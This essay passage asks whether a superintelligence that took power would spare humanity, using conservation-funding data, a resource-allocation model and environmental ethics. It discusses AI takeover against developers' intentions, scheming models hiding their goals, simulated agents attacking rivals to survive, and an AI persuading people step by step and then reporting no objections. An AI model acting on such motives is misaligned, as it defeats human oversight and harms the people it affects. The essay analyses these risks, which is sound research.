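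Tests in which models have to act give mixed results. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of simulated agents in a world that was running out of energy. Agents run by GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when they were told the situation was a game. Claude models tended to share, and three other OpenAI models never attacked. The published averages are consistent with six trials per condition, so these percentages probably represent five attacks and one attack. The potential victims were also simulated agents, not people.

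*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) studied how three models resolved everyday dilemmas of the kind people post on social media. All three gave the lowest priority to "Benevolence & Connection" and preferred "Exploration & Growth". A model that advises someone to take a job far from her family may be putting her interests first, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model cares about people.

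### From chatbots to a superintelligence

Some developers try to instill concern for people. Anthropic says in a report on sabotage risk, quoted in the LessWrong post *Genuine question*, that it trains its model to have "human-like positive traits such as honesty, warmth, intellectual curiosity, and a prosocial disposition". It wants the model to carry these traits into new situations as a wise person would, and believes it has largely succeeded. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* reports that the document describing Claude's intended character invites Claude to hold its values as things it "cares about and endorses".

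Christiano's comparison with evolution looks stronger in this light, since nobody was trying to make humans kind. But a company's tests of its own product can only partly show whether an attempt to make an AI kind has worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". That rating describes the danger from a supervised model with limited abilities, so it doesn't show what the model would do if humans could no longer affect it.

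A model that cared slightly about people would choose to save lives on a questionnaire, but so would one that had only learned which answers its trainers reward. If both were equally likely to answer that way, the answer would not help researchers tell them apart. The tests also detect only preferences strong enough to affect ordinary choices. A concern with a trillionth of the weight of a model's other motives would make no visible difference unless those motives were almost exactly balanced.

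The AI in the conservation argument would have taken power against its developers' intentions, so well-behaved chatbots are a poor sample for predicting its motives. It would probably also have had much more training than they have, and might have redesigned itself.

Carlsmith thinks researchers can still make progress by training models in known ways and then checking how they behave in unfamiliar situations. He warns that this works only if the models aren't scheming, since a model hiding its goals would try to mislead researchers about how it will behave.

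## Whether slight concern would be enough to pay a small cost

Bernard Arnault has $170 billion but doesn't give you $77, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be no more generous with sunlight. This comparison leaves out the slight concern for humans that the conservation argument attributes to the AI. The argument's fourth premise is that this concern would be enough for the AI to give up the few resources needed to preserve humanity.

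Yudkowsky was attacking a narrower claim, made by some people who want faster AI development, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The post he was answering relied on size alone and rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about humans. The comparison succeeds against that claim, because wealth alone gives an agent no reason to share. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement adds that hardly anyone keeps a pile of 41 stones at home or puts out enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill, though either would take very little money or effort.

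Yudkowsky concedes that Arnault would pay for something he wanted, but thinks Arnault's $170 billion matters very little, since Yudkowsky could buy a $77 Lego set too. But wealth affects how much a person has to want something before buying it. A student with $80 left for the week would have to want the Lego set badly, while Arnault could buy it on a whim. Whether growing richer would similarly make a superintelligence more willing to spend resources on something it wants only slightly depends on how it values additional resources.

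### Peaches and apples

In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that preserving humanity would take so little that "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would outweigh the incidental gains from taking more resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research called such reasoning a fallacy. The commenter imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. If the two fruits sold for the same price, the shopper would spend the whole budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples. A taste for variety could change that, but if apples were only the shopper's tenth favorite fruit, the first five might provide enough variety.

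The shopper puts each dollar to its best use, so none goes to a weak preference. An AI that thought this way would compare preserving Earth with whatever else it could do with the same resources, even if they were a small share of its total. Yudkowsky and Soares apply a similar test in the supplement. They expect an AI to supply the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on only if it cares about the result, or the consequences of that result, more than anything else it could achieve with that power.

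An agent could instead reserve a share of its resources for an aim, however rich it became. A family that always gives 1 percent of its income to charity gives more after a pay rise, without weighing the extra donation against a nicer holiday. Greenblatt says he has this sort of concern in mind, where an AI would allocate between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources to keeping humans alive even after learning that it was extremely rich. He calls the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, and agrees that the value of whole galaxies could outweigh such a preference.

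This makes the fourth premise nearly true by definition, provided the cost is below the share. It also makes the third premise harder to establish, because showing that an AI would rather have humans alive than dead is no longer enough. Another commenter expects most AIs to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, since humans are so prominent in the training data, but doubts that an AI would give up a solar system's worth of computers to keep them. Similarly, when a language model chooses saving a life over receiving money, its choice shows which it prefers, but not whether it would give up a billionth of everything it could ever have.

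Greenblatt estimates a 20 percent or so chance that slight motivation would fail to protect people from industrial expansion, mainly because the AI might be impatient, competing or careless. The commenter who used the peaches example thinks that slight motivation fails by default, unless the AI has some extra feature that makes it effective. Greenblatt denies that he is assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. Still, something has to make the amount an AI will give up to preserve humanity rise with its wealth, and the two still disagreed at the end about how natural that would be.

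### A model of the decision

Let *R* be the total resources an AI could eventually control, measured in suns, where one sun is all the energy a star like the Sun can supply. Preserving humanity takes a fixed amount *K*, the sunlight Earth intercepts, plus a share *d* of *R*, which the AI loses by expanding later. The AI keeps *R* − *K* − *dR*.

For illustration, let *R* be 4 × 10²⁰ suns (4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each), and let *K* be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ suns, based on Yudkowsky's fraction. Let *d* be 10⁻⁹. Greenblatt thinks the AI would probably lose less than that even by leaving Earth intact.

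Suppose first that the AI has linear returns, so each extra sun is worth as much to it as the last. Preserving humanity then means losing *K* + *dR*, or about 400 billion suns. As the AI grows richer, this loss stays at *K* if there is no delay and grows with *R* if there is one.

Now suppose the AI has logarithmic returns, a form of diminishing returns in which every doubling of resources is worth the same. Going from one sun to two matters as much to it as going from a billion to two billion. The loss is ln *R* − ln(*R* − *K* − *dR*), which is very close to *K*/*R* + *d* when both terms are small. As the AI grows richer, *K*/*R* shrinks toward zero and the loss falls toward *d*.

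| Total resources (*R*) | Loss with linear returns, in suns | Loss with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One sun | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One galaxy | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 billion galaxies | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The AI preserves humanity if it values human survival more than the resources it would give up. With linear returns and the full 4 billion galaxies, survival has to be worth more than four galaxies to it. With logarithmic returns, the loss is only a billionth of a unit of value, while doubling the AI's resources is worth 0.69 units, so the AI has to value human survival only about a 700-millionth as much as doubling its resources.

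Keeping humans alive would take the same billionth of either AI's resources, but the AIs differ in how much they would give up as they get richer. Suppose each expects to control a single sun and would give up a millionth of it to keep humans alive. Both then discover that 4 × 10²⁰ suns are within reach. The AI with linear returns would still give up only a millionth of a sun, which is now 400 quadrillion times too little to keep humans alive. The AI with logarithmic returns would give up a millionth of the new total, which is a thousand times more than it needs to.

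Logarithmic returns also explain how an agent could spend a fixed share of its budget on a minor aim while still putting each dollar to its best use. If it values spending *x* on its main aim and *y* on the minor one at *a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*, it does best by spending the share *b*/(*a* + *b*) on the minor aim, whether it has $10 or $10 billion. The more it has already spent on the main aim, the less another dollar there is worth, until that dollar is worth more spent on the minor aim.

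A reader on Redwood Research's site suggested how an AI could spare people even without diminishing returns. Killing a person would lose it one unit of value and using a star would gain it 1,000, so killing 8 billion people would cancel the gain from 8 million stars. The reader expected such an AI to slow its industrial expansion rather than kill everyone, though not to give people more than they needed to live. In the model, this penalty is enough for the AI to leave Earth its sunlight but far too small for it to accept the full delay. That delay would lose it 400 billion stars, 50,000 times as many as the penalty is worth, so it would wait only about an hour. It would accept the full delay only if it valued each human life at 50 stars or more.

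A real AI might have many motives with different kinds of returns. Yudkowsky suspects that training could produce an AI whose goals have a hundred odd pieces, at least one of which it could always satisfy a little better by using more energy. That piece could outweigh a slight concern for humans. Suppose the AI with logarithmic returns also valued each sun at a billionth of a unit. With one sun, this would hardly affect its decisions. With 4 × 10²⁰ suns, it would lose another 400 units from the delay. A concern worth a millionth of a unit, which was a thousand times stronger than necessary with logarithmic returns alone, would now be 400 million times too weak.

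This happens because the model adds all the motives together. If a mind worked more like Christiano's economy of many small agents, each with its own budget, the part that wanted endless energy couldn't take the kind part's share. The kind part would still have to compensate the others for the delay, so its budget would have to be at least *d*. A budget of a trillionth, the low end of Greenblatt's range, would cover a delay of only about two days.

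### The charge of scope insensitivity

Another commenter accused Greenblatt of expecting a superintelligence to share the human scope insensitivity seen in the bird study. The commenter argued that humans may care about something just enough to spend billionths of their resources on it, but that a superintelligence is unlikely to do the same, because a general version of this habit would badly damage its abilities.

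The objection is convincing against an AI that can't tell large quantities from small ones, since an AI that treated 2,000 tons of steel and 200,000 tons as much the same couldn't run a shipyard. But an agent can measure quantities accurately and still value its second galaxy less than its first. Diminishing returns can even be an advantage. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a fair coin that triples her stake if it lands heads and loses it if it lands tails. If the value she places on money is linear, she bets everything on each toss because that gives the highest average winnings, and after ten tosses she has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having nothing left. If it is logarithmic, she bets a quarter of her money each time, and her fortune tends to grow.

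Greenblatt replied only that a superintelligence's preferences might plausibly not have entirely linear returns and might be very inhuman. The commenter who mentioned peaches accepted that share-based concern fits some human behavior and minds made of bargaining parts, but thought it a poor fit for an ordinary agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the behavior that earns the most reward. This seems right for an AI that learned to want as many points as possible, but it is less clear for one that learned to want a correct answer, since a billionth galaxy would add very little to its chance of being right.

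Yudkowsky warns against relying on such modest wants. A lazy person with tireless genies might set them to work precisely because he was lazy. Likewise, an AI that is content with a good enough result could get it by building a successor that wants the best possible result, or by rewriting itself. It might do neither, but modest wants at the start don't guarantee modest use of resources later.

### Respect for those already there

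Greenblatt's other reply doesn't depend on diminishing returns. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor humans just because they were using the matter first. It would turn Earth into whatever it valued most, which would almost certainly not be the people now living there. But an AI could also care about how it treats agents that already exist. Similarly, a woman who wants the largest possible garden may still refuse to seize her neighbor's land, without first comparing the value of his vegetables with that of her roses.

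He thinks people commonly have such motives. In his view, even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts mainly by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources if leaving them alone took such a small share of the total.

An AI could have this sort of respect and still have linear returns on everything else. But slight respect has a limit, which might be a fixed quantity rather than a share of the AI's resources. The gardener might leave her neighbor's land alone until someone offered her a thousand acres to take it. If an AI would stop respecting humans once doing so meant losing some fixed number of stars, the four galaxies it would lose through delay could easily exceed that number.

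Some commenters doubted that people are as respectful as Greenblatt supposes. One suspected that, after enough reflection, they themselves would most prefer a universe without biological humans. Another imagined a planet of conscious beings who mostly believe that the best future is for a superintelligence to turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention, however strongly the inhabitants objected. But those humans would be intervening partly to save the children, so the example is weak evidence of how they would treat aliens who only wanted to be left alone.

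A commenter also objected that respect for the actual preferences of existing agents is a very narrow target among all the motives a mind could have. The commenter thought that if an AI had a decent chance of hitting it, AI alignment would be 90 percent solved. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect even though the target is narrow, and that commercial training alone is reasonably likely to produce a small amount of it in an AI. The dispute then returns to how far the human example applies to AI.

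### Competing small aims

An AI that reserves a share of its resources for each small aim can still run out if it has too many aims. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault gave $77 to random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them. Far more things than that are possible, so he would be very unlikely to fund any particular one. One of Greenblatt's commenters similarly worried that an AI might care about humans but care at least as much about a nearly endless number of other things. If it had more than a billion aims of equal weight, none could receive a full billionth of its resources. The commenter thought it strange to be confident, without more argument, that an AI would set aside a share for humans and have no other aims competing for it.

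Yudkowsky's comparison covers everything Arnault could pay for, whereas an AI would divide its resources only among the aims it actually had. Human survival is more likely than most possible aims to be one of them, because people feature so heavily in AI training data. A single delay can also serve several aims. If the AI paused for a month to move people into shelters, it could use the same month to collect whales and chimpanzees, or to record whatever else on Earth it found interesting.

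Aims conflict more directly when they require the same planet. The commenter who mentioned peaches asked why an AI that acts on small motives to spare humans wouldn't also act on small motives to do something else with Earth. It might kill everyone while making the planet beautiful, filling it with intelligent life or maximizing obedience to the law. Greenblatt answered that an AI could keep humans alive with few resources even while doing something that destroyed Earth. This addresses rival plans for the planet, but not a slight preference for humans to be dead. Christiano's point about tiny preferences applies to that preference too.

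One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI refusing to spare Earth because every earlier generation of AI would then want an Earth too. This would be a weak excuse for an AI that had 4 × 10²⁰ suns and set aside some resources for its minor goals, since giving a thousand generations a star each would take less than three quintillionths of what it had. An AI that instead used every star for whatever it valued most could refuse both the earlier AIs and humans, even if it wished them all well.

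## Selective protection and altered species

A superintelligence that cared enough about humans to keep them would still have to decide which humans to keep, and in what form. The argument's fifth premise is that the result would be what people mean by humanity surviving. The way people treat other species gives some reason to doubt this. They protect the animals they like far more readily than the rest, and they have tried to wipe out a few species and bred others into forms that suit them.

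### How American agencies choose

In *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), the economists Metrick and Weitzman examined which traits predicted whether the United States protected an animal under the Endangered Species Act, and how much agencies then spent on it. They called some traits "scientific", such as the risk of extinction and the lack of close relatives, and others "visceral", such as body size and whether people think of the animal as a higher form of life.

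Visceral and scientific traits both influenced decisions about legal protection, but visceral traits mattered more. Size and taxonomic class also helped explain spending. Agencies even spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk. *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1996) again found that visceral traits mattered much more than scientific ones.

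Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999) reports that governments spent $12.6 million between 1989 and 1991 on the grizzly bear, which has healthy populations in Alaska and Canada. They spent less than $10,000 on the sand skink, a small Florida lizard that is the only member of its genus and was in real danger of extinction.

In *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, Borck fitted the same models to a data set more than a quarter larger, covering vertebrates from 1989 to 1997. He measured danger with a five-point ranking by the Nature Conservancy, a private conservation group, in which 1 means critically imperiled and 5 means stable. He then estimated the chance of legal protection for animals 55 centimeters long with a ranking of 2. A bird had a 72 percent chance, a reptile 64 percent, a mammal 59 percent, a fish 38 percent and an amphibian 17 percent. Being the only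 species in a genus made no detectable difference.

Since 1982 the law has required officials to consider only scientific criteria when deciding which species to protect. When Borck left out the species listed before then, taxonomic class still mattered, but length no longer did. The reptiles' lead over the mammals suggests that cuteness isn't the whole explanation.

Borck confirmed that the more endangered species received less money. Five of the 15 best-funded vertebrates had the most serious danger ranking, compared with 12 of the 15 worst-funded. Metrick and Weitzman suspected that the cause was charisma, which they could not measure directly. People may look after appealing animals earlier, so these animals are in less danger when they join the list. Borck adds that an obscure animal may be listed only when it is nearly gone. Cost could also contribute, since McCarthy and colleagues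 found that the most threatened birds were the cheapest to help.

Conflict with people affected spending more than the official priorities did. The Fish and Wildlife Service ranks species for funding on an 18-point scale and uses conflict with economic development only to break ties. In Borck's model, such a conflict raised spending more than 25 times as much as a one-point improvement in rank, so a species with the lowest priority and a conflict received more than one with the highest priority and no conflict. The northern spotted owl, whose decline led to limits on logging, received $26.4 million in three years, although it is a subspecies with close relatives in little danger. Agencies probably spend so much on these animals because the law forces them to settle the dispute, whereas an AI that had taken over would face no such law.

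### Conservation money around the world

In *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025) matched about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years to the Red List and found a similar pattern. Only about 6 percent of threatened species had received any money, and 29 percent of the funding went to species in the safest category, "least concern".

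The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) reports $1.93 billion in conservation funding from 37 governments and nongovernmental organizations. This averages about $77 million a year, so the sample covers only a small part of what people spend on threatened species. Vertebrates received 83 percent of the money. Plants and invertebrates received 6.6 percent each, and fungi and algae together received less than 0.2 percent, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025).

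The spending was also uneven within the favored groups. Of the money for reptiles, 87 percent went to the seven species of sea turtle, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened. Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation*, report that 92 percent of mammal species received nothing. Elephants received more than $73.5 million, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined. Elephants have now filled the available habitat in many regions, and some managers give them contraceptives. Freshwater snails and their relatives account for 30 percent of recently documented extinctions, but few donors are interested in them.

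The 6 percent figure probably understates how many species benefit, because a project that protects a forest for one species also helps others that live there, such as beetles. But the bias can reinforce itself. Hughes says in *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (Lee, 2025) that collaborators have often switched to studying other animals because theirs was hard to fund. Biologists then know less about the neglected species, which makes it harder to show that those species need help.

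An AI that shared this habit might preserve the humans it found most appealing and neglect the rest. GPT-4o's unequal valuation of Japanese and American lives hints at such favoritism. But conservationists choose between species because they don't have enough money to save them all. Their choices show which species people prefer, not that people would let the sand skink die if saving it took nothing. An AI that could save everyone with a billionth of its resources would have much less need to choose.

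### Pandas, earwigs and frogs

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that humans with wonderful technology might be able to preserve nature and still have everything else they want. But they object that people prefer to preserve the parts of nature they find beautiful or interesting. They contrast the panda with the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, which they say stayed obscure until going extinct.

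The panda is a popular animal that has benefited from attention. The IUCN moved it from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2016, when there were a little under 1,900 in the wild. The giant earwig lived only on the South Atlantic island of Saint Helena and grew to about 8 centimeters. The last confirmed sighting of a live one was in 1967. London Zoo did not send an expedition to look for it until 1988, and the IUCN declared it extinct in 2014.

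The gastric-brooding frog is a weaker example. Females of its two species, both from Queensland, Australia, swallowed their eggs and raised the young in their stomachs. Biologists were fascinated and hoped to learn how the frogs switched off their stomach acid. Both species disappeared in the 1980s, one of them within about a year of its discovery. A fungal disease was probably a major cause, but scientists did not identify it until the late 1990s, so more affection for the frogs might not have saved them.

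### Species people try to eliminate

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which they say kill half a million children a year. The figure is roughly right, though the children die from the parasites the mosquitoes carry. The World Health Organization estimated about 600,000 malaria deaths in 2023, around three-quarters of them among children under five.

Some researchers hope to suppress these mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London wiped out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria in Africa, within 11 generations by using a gene drive that makes females sterile. Nobody had released gene drive mosquitoes in the wild by the end of 2025. In August of that year, Burkina Faso's government stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research group that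 had just released genetically modified males there that did not carry a gene drive. The proposals concern a few of the world's roughly 3,500 mosquito species, and their supporters mostly aim to make those few too rare to spread malaria.

The campaign against the New World screwworm has gone much further. This fly lays its eggs on the wounds of livestock, wild animals and sometimes people, and its larvae eat living flesh. In the 1950s American scientists began breeding huge numbers of the flies, sterilizing them with radiation and releasing them. Female screwworms normally mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. By 2006 the United States and its partners had cleared the fly from North and Central America as far south as Panama, though it remained in South America and parts of the Caribbean. In 2023 it began spreading back north from Panama, and in September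 2025 Mexico found a case less than 70 miles from the Texas border. The United States closed the border to Mexican cattle and began expanding its supply of sterile flies.

People have come closer to eliminating the entire species of Guinea worm, a parasite that emerges painfully through the skin and that very few people want to save. Human cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024, though the worm also survives in dogs and other animals.

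These campaigns show that people who want to preserve species still make exceptions for those that cause serious harm. A superintelligence might make the same exception for humans if they could still threaten it. If they could not, the better comparison would be with harmless species that people find ugly, which governments don't run campaigns to exterminate.

### A wish to preserve, mixed with other wishes

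Yudkowsky and Soares also use the parasites to raise the possibility that people would preserve a species in a form they liked better. They ask whether most people would want to keep screwworms, botflies and jewel wasps exactly as they are if technology allowed any change. People could at least engineer the parasites to anesthetize their hosts or to lay their eggs in plants.

If an AI's wish to preserve things were mixed with its other preferences in the same way, it might find some ordinary human state of mind as horrible as people find the screwworm's way of feeding. It might then keep humans but remove that part of them, as in the example of humans without music or loneliness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real changes to be more complicated and impossible to predict.

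The parasite example is hypothetical, but dogs are a real case of the same thing. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into smaller, tamer animals that are more dependent on humans. Breeders gave the bulldog a flat face because people liked the look, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Their owners often love them dearly, so people can evidently love an animal and still change it in ways that make its life worse.

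But people also value animals for being unaltered. Most people who donate to save tigers want wild tigers, and would feel cheated if conservationists replaced them with a gentle breed that ate grain. Krutilla's canyon was valuable partly because nobody had altered it. An AI interested in humans as part of the world's history could have a similar reason to leave them as they are. The argument from mixed motives therefore shows that an AI might change the humans it preserved, but not that it probably would.

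Changing the parasites would also be kind to their hosts. The same reasoning applies to humans, who raise and kill tens of billions of animals a year for food. An AI that cared a little about every weak creature, including chickens, might want to change what humans eat or how they feel about animals. It would be treating humans roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares would treat the screwworm. The more kinds of creatures an AI cared about, the more likely it would be to interfere in this way.

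A commenter in the discussion between Soares and Christiano worried that if an AI could pick up a trillionth of concern for weak agents, it could also pick up a trillionth of some other human-like preference, such as enjoyment of an enemy's suffering or a desire for arbitrary power over others. The commenter thought they might prefer death to the result. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with their own wishes, and said he was only disputing the claim that it wouldn't care at all. He thought training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, since spite would rarely help an AI in training. The commenter answered that spite might emerge when developers train AIs against one another or try to teach an AI a sense of justice.

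### What it means to give weak agents what they want

In the discussion of Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano says that humans have more than "some preferences about the aesthetics of cows" and also care slightly about what other agents want, even powerless ones. His argument doesn't depend on people finding weak creatures attractive. Soares uses the word "pseudokindness" for what Christiano calls kindness, because he thinks "kindness" makes people assume that they know what an agent with this trait would do.

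Soares thinks there are many ways to satisfy the preferences of weak agents, and that most of them would not give people what they would want on reflection. For example, an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would use theirs in a way that left them alive and well. Soares notes that many teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to these forever if they had the power. The problem is even harder with a baby, who has no opinion on whether to grow up, so an AI trying to satisfy the baby's preferences would have to decide that itself.

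Yudkowsky uses the term "coherent extrapolated volition" for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work this out, but argues that it could just as well satisfy what people say they want, or what their behavior suggests they want. He sees no reason why an AI should care about people in the way they would choose.

Soares doubts that humans would pass this test either. If people met a young alien civilization, they could fulfill the aliens' desires, leave them alone to mature, or influence their development by teaching them "the meaning of friendship". He guesses that people would teach them about friendship. Similarly, on a smaller scale, he would rather make fish wiser than simply satisfy them. He thinks this is how an agent can end up giving nothing to an aim that takes only a millionth of its resources, because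 it spends those resources on something slightly different that it likes better.

Christiano replies that ordinary people who want to help someone ask what that person wants, and try something else if the person hates the proposed help. He allows that some utilitarians might, without reflection, "help" humans in a way that most humans consider as bad as murder, but he thinks this is unusual. He imagines a weaker species discussing the humans who are about to arrive. One member hopes the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain the humans will have strong opinions about how their society should look and will transform it into something as bad as death. Christiano thinks the first is much closer to the truth, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually think in terms of autonomy and self-determination.

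Soares answered that he worried more about help that creatures would accept step by step than about help they would reject at once. If their preferences were inconsistent, they might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would never have agreed to go at the start. Christiano thought an AI could avoid killing everyone without solving this problem, and he seems right. Not wanting to die out is among the simplest human wishes, as another commenter pointed out, so almost any attempt to work out what people want should detect it. Soares's objection is a better reason to expect that an AI would alter humans than that it would kill them.

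### Leaving a species alone

Another participant asked why the worst result wouldn't be that humans left the aliens alone, since someone worried about ruining the aliens' lives could decline to give them any power or wisdom. The participant added that a person who cares about what aliens want can also care about how the aliens would choose to reflect on it. A different commenter would apply the golden rule, teaching the aliens about friendship only if the commenter would be glad to have aliens teach them an unfamiliar value.

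An AI expanding its industry on Earth could not leave humans alone by doing nothing, as humans can with a distant planet. It would have to build elsewhere or move people into shelters, which would already transform their lives. Leaving people alone therefore takes more resources than keeping them in some altered form. Christiano says he doesn't think humans would have to die if an AI used a billionth of its resources to preserve them, but he accepts that at a trillionth, the difference between living people and stored copies of their minds becomes important.

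Soares had guessed that the possible forms of caring were so varied that people would end up dead. By the end of the exchange, he was moving "somewhat" toward the view that an AI with unintended goals would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly raised the chance of this to at least one in 1,000, but said he was unsure what he would eventually conclude. He still doubted that an AI would do right by people in the ordinary sense.

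### Creatures that can object

The species that humans conserve can't say what they want. A panda can refuse food or try to escape, but it can't comment on a breeding program, so conservationists have to guess at its interests, and their own tastes can influence the guess. Humans could tell an AI in detail what they want, and have already written a great deal about it. The edited screwworm is therefore a poor guide to how an AI that cares about preferences would treat humans. An AI that values humans only as interesting objects would have no reason to ask what they want, so their ability to tell it would make no difference.

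The closest evidence about creatures that can object comes from how powerful people have treated weaker ones. Starting in the nineteenth century, governments in the United States, Canada and Australia took many Indigenous children from their families and tried to make them give up their languages and customs. Many officials and missionaries involved believed they were helping. Parents objected, often desperately, but the schools and removals continued for generations. Some motives, such as the wish for Indigenous land, had nothing to do with kindness, so the policy isn't a pure case of help gone wrong, but it is still a serious counterexample to the idea that helpers stop when the people they are helping object.

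All three governments have since apologized. India now forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have shot arrows at visitors to keep them away. These changes support Christiano's view that respect for other people's wishes is a real part of human kindness, though that respect took a long time to prevail over the wish to improve people.

Being able to speak also exposes people to a danger that pandas don't face, since an AI that wanted people's consent to a change could talk them into it. If the AI was far better at persuasion than any human, it could probably get them to agree to almost anything by proposing it in small enough steps, and it could then sincerely report that nobody had objected.

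## Saving a species and protecting its members

Conservationists count a program as a success if the species survives, whatever happens to its original members. Every mountain gorilla alive today will be dead in a century, but a program to conserve the species will have worked if their descendants still live in the forest. Kindness in Christiano's sense, by contrast, concerns what the particular agents alive now want. One participant in his exchange with Soares remarked that people often do a lot to protect endangered species while doing next to nothing for the preferences of individual animals.

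The difference hardly matters when the species and its members need the same thing, such as an end to poaching. When their needs conflict, philosophers disagree about which should take priority.

### Duties to species and duties to animals

In *Duties to Endangered Species*, Holmes Rolston III (1995), one of the founders of environmental ethics, puts the species before its individual members. He thinks of a species as a living line of descent that passes through its members. When one Chapman's rhododendron dies, another grows in its place, but the death of the last one ends a line that took millions of years to form, along with everything that might have descended from it. He calls this "superkilling". An individual plant is one token of a type, and he holds that "the type is more important than the token". The deaths of individuals can even be good for the species, since natural selection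 works through them. He accepts that people may override the duty to a species if it is a pest or a disease organism.

Rolston concedes that a species can't feel or want anything. Lilly-Marlene Russow argued in "Why Do Species Matter?" (1981) that it is a confusion to speak of a species having value. One of her test cases was a pair of American birds, the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole, which ornithologists merged into one species in 1973 and separated again in 1995. It would be odd if people's obligations to the birds had changed each time. Russow argued that people usually value the beauty of individual animals. *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Blog of the APA, 2023) quotes a passage in which she writes that we admire the grace of the particular Bengal tigers we may meet, not of the species *Panthera tigris*. On her account, people worry about rare animals because they will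 seldom get to see one.

Tom Regan also puts individuals first, but for their own sake. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argues that people should save endangered animals because each one has rights against those who would poach it or destroy its habitat, and that the size of the population makes no moral difference. He worries that campaigns for rare animals lead people to believe that trapping common ones is acceptable, according to the extract in the Animal Ethics blog post *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012).

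Of these views, only Regan's would lead a superintelligence to protect an ordinary person. An AI that agreed with Rolston would want the human lineage to continue. One that admired people as Russow admires tigers would want some people to look at, but far fewer than there are now. Most people who give money to save gorillas have probably never considered which of these views they hold. The science writer Emma Marris has, and Undark reports that she finds it hard to justify valuing a species beyond the animals in it, yet remains deeply drawn to biodiversity. An AI might likewise be attached to humanity as a species, even if that attachment were hard to justify.

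### The charge of "environmental fascism"

In his 1980 essay *Animal Liberation*, J. Baird Callicott drew uncomfortable conclusions from the priority of wholes over parts. He was defending the ecologist Aldo Leopold's "land ethic", which judges an act by whether it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". By this standard, hunting white-tailed deer can be a duty where there are so many that they damage the forest. Callicott wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer, or any other specimen, is inversely proportional to the population of its species.

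Callicott applied the rule to people too. There are about 1,000 mountain gorillas and 8 billion humans, so under it one gorilla would be roughly 8 million times as precious as one human. He suggested that there should perhaps be twice as many people as bears. The world has a little over a million bears, so his ratio would allow about 0.03 percent of the people now alive.

Regan called this kind of thinking "environmental fascism". Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, collects similar reactions, including William Aiken's warning that such an ethic would require humans to "eliminate 90 percent of our numbers". Hassan points out that nothing in the theory favors one race or nation. He thinks the fair version of the complaint is that the theory lets the good of the environment override fundamental rights such as the right to life.

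Callicott has since repudiated many of the essay's conclusions. In *The Land Ethic*, he replies to Regan that Leopold meant to add to ordinary human ethics, not replace it. He uses two further principles to settle conflicts. Duties to older and closer communities, such as a family, come before duties to newer and more distant ones, but a much stronger interest can reverse that order. His example is logging in the forests of the northern spotted owl. Loggers belong to the human community, so their interests initially take priority. But the loggers stand to lose jobs, for which they can be compensated, while the owl could go extinct, so protecting the owl takes precedence. That would change if saving the forest meant killing the loggers. Hassan reports that some critics say such repairs borrow from theories that the land ethic was supposed to do without.

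Whether or not Callicott's repair protects people from other humans, it would do little to protect them from an AI. In his account, humans are safe from a cull because the person deciding is also human and owes other humans more than he owes the forest. A superintelligence might regard other AIs as its closest community. If it cared about all species equally, it might favor culling humans, because they are the main reason so many other species are in danger.

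### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

Barred owls, as well as logging, now threaten the spotted owl. They come from eastern North America and spread to the Pacific coast during the twentieth century. They are larger and more aggressive than spotted owls, take over their territories, and eat much of the same prey.

In an experiment published in 2021, David Wiens and colleagues compared places where researchers shot barred owls with similar places where they did not. The researchers killed 2,485 barred owls across five study areas. Spotted owl numbers then fell by 0.2 percent a year with the shooting and 12.1 percent a year without it. At those rates, a population of 1,000 spotted owls would drop to about 940 after 30 years with the shooting and about 20 without it.

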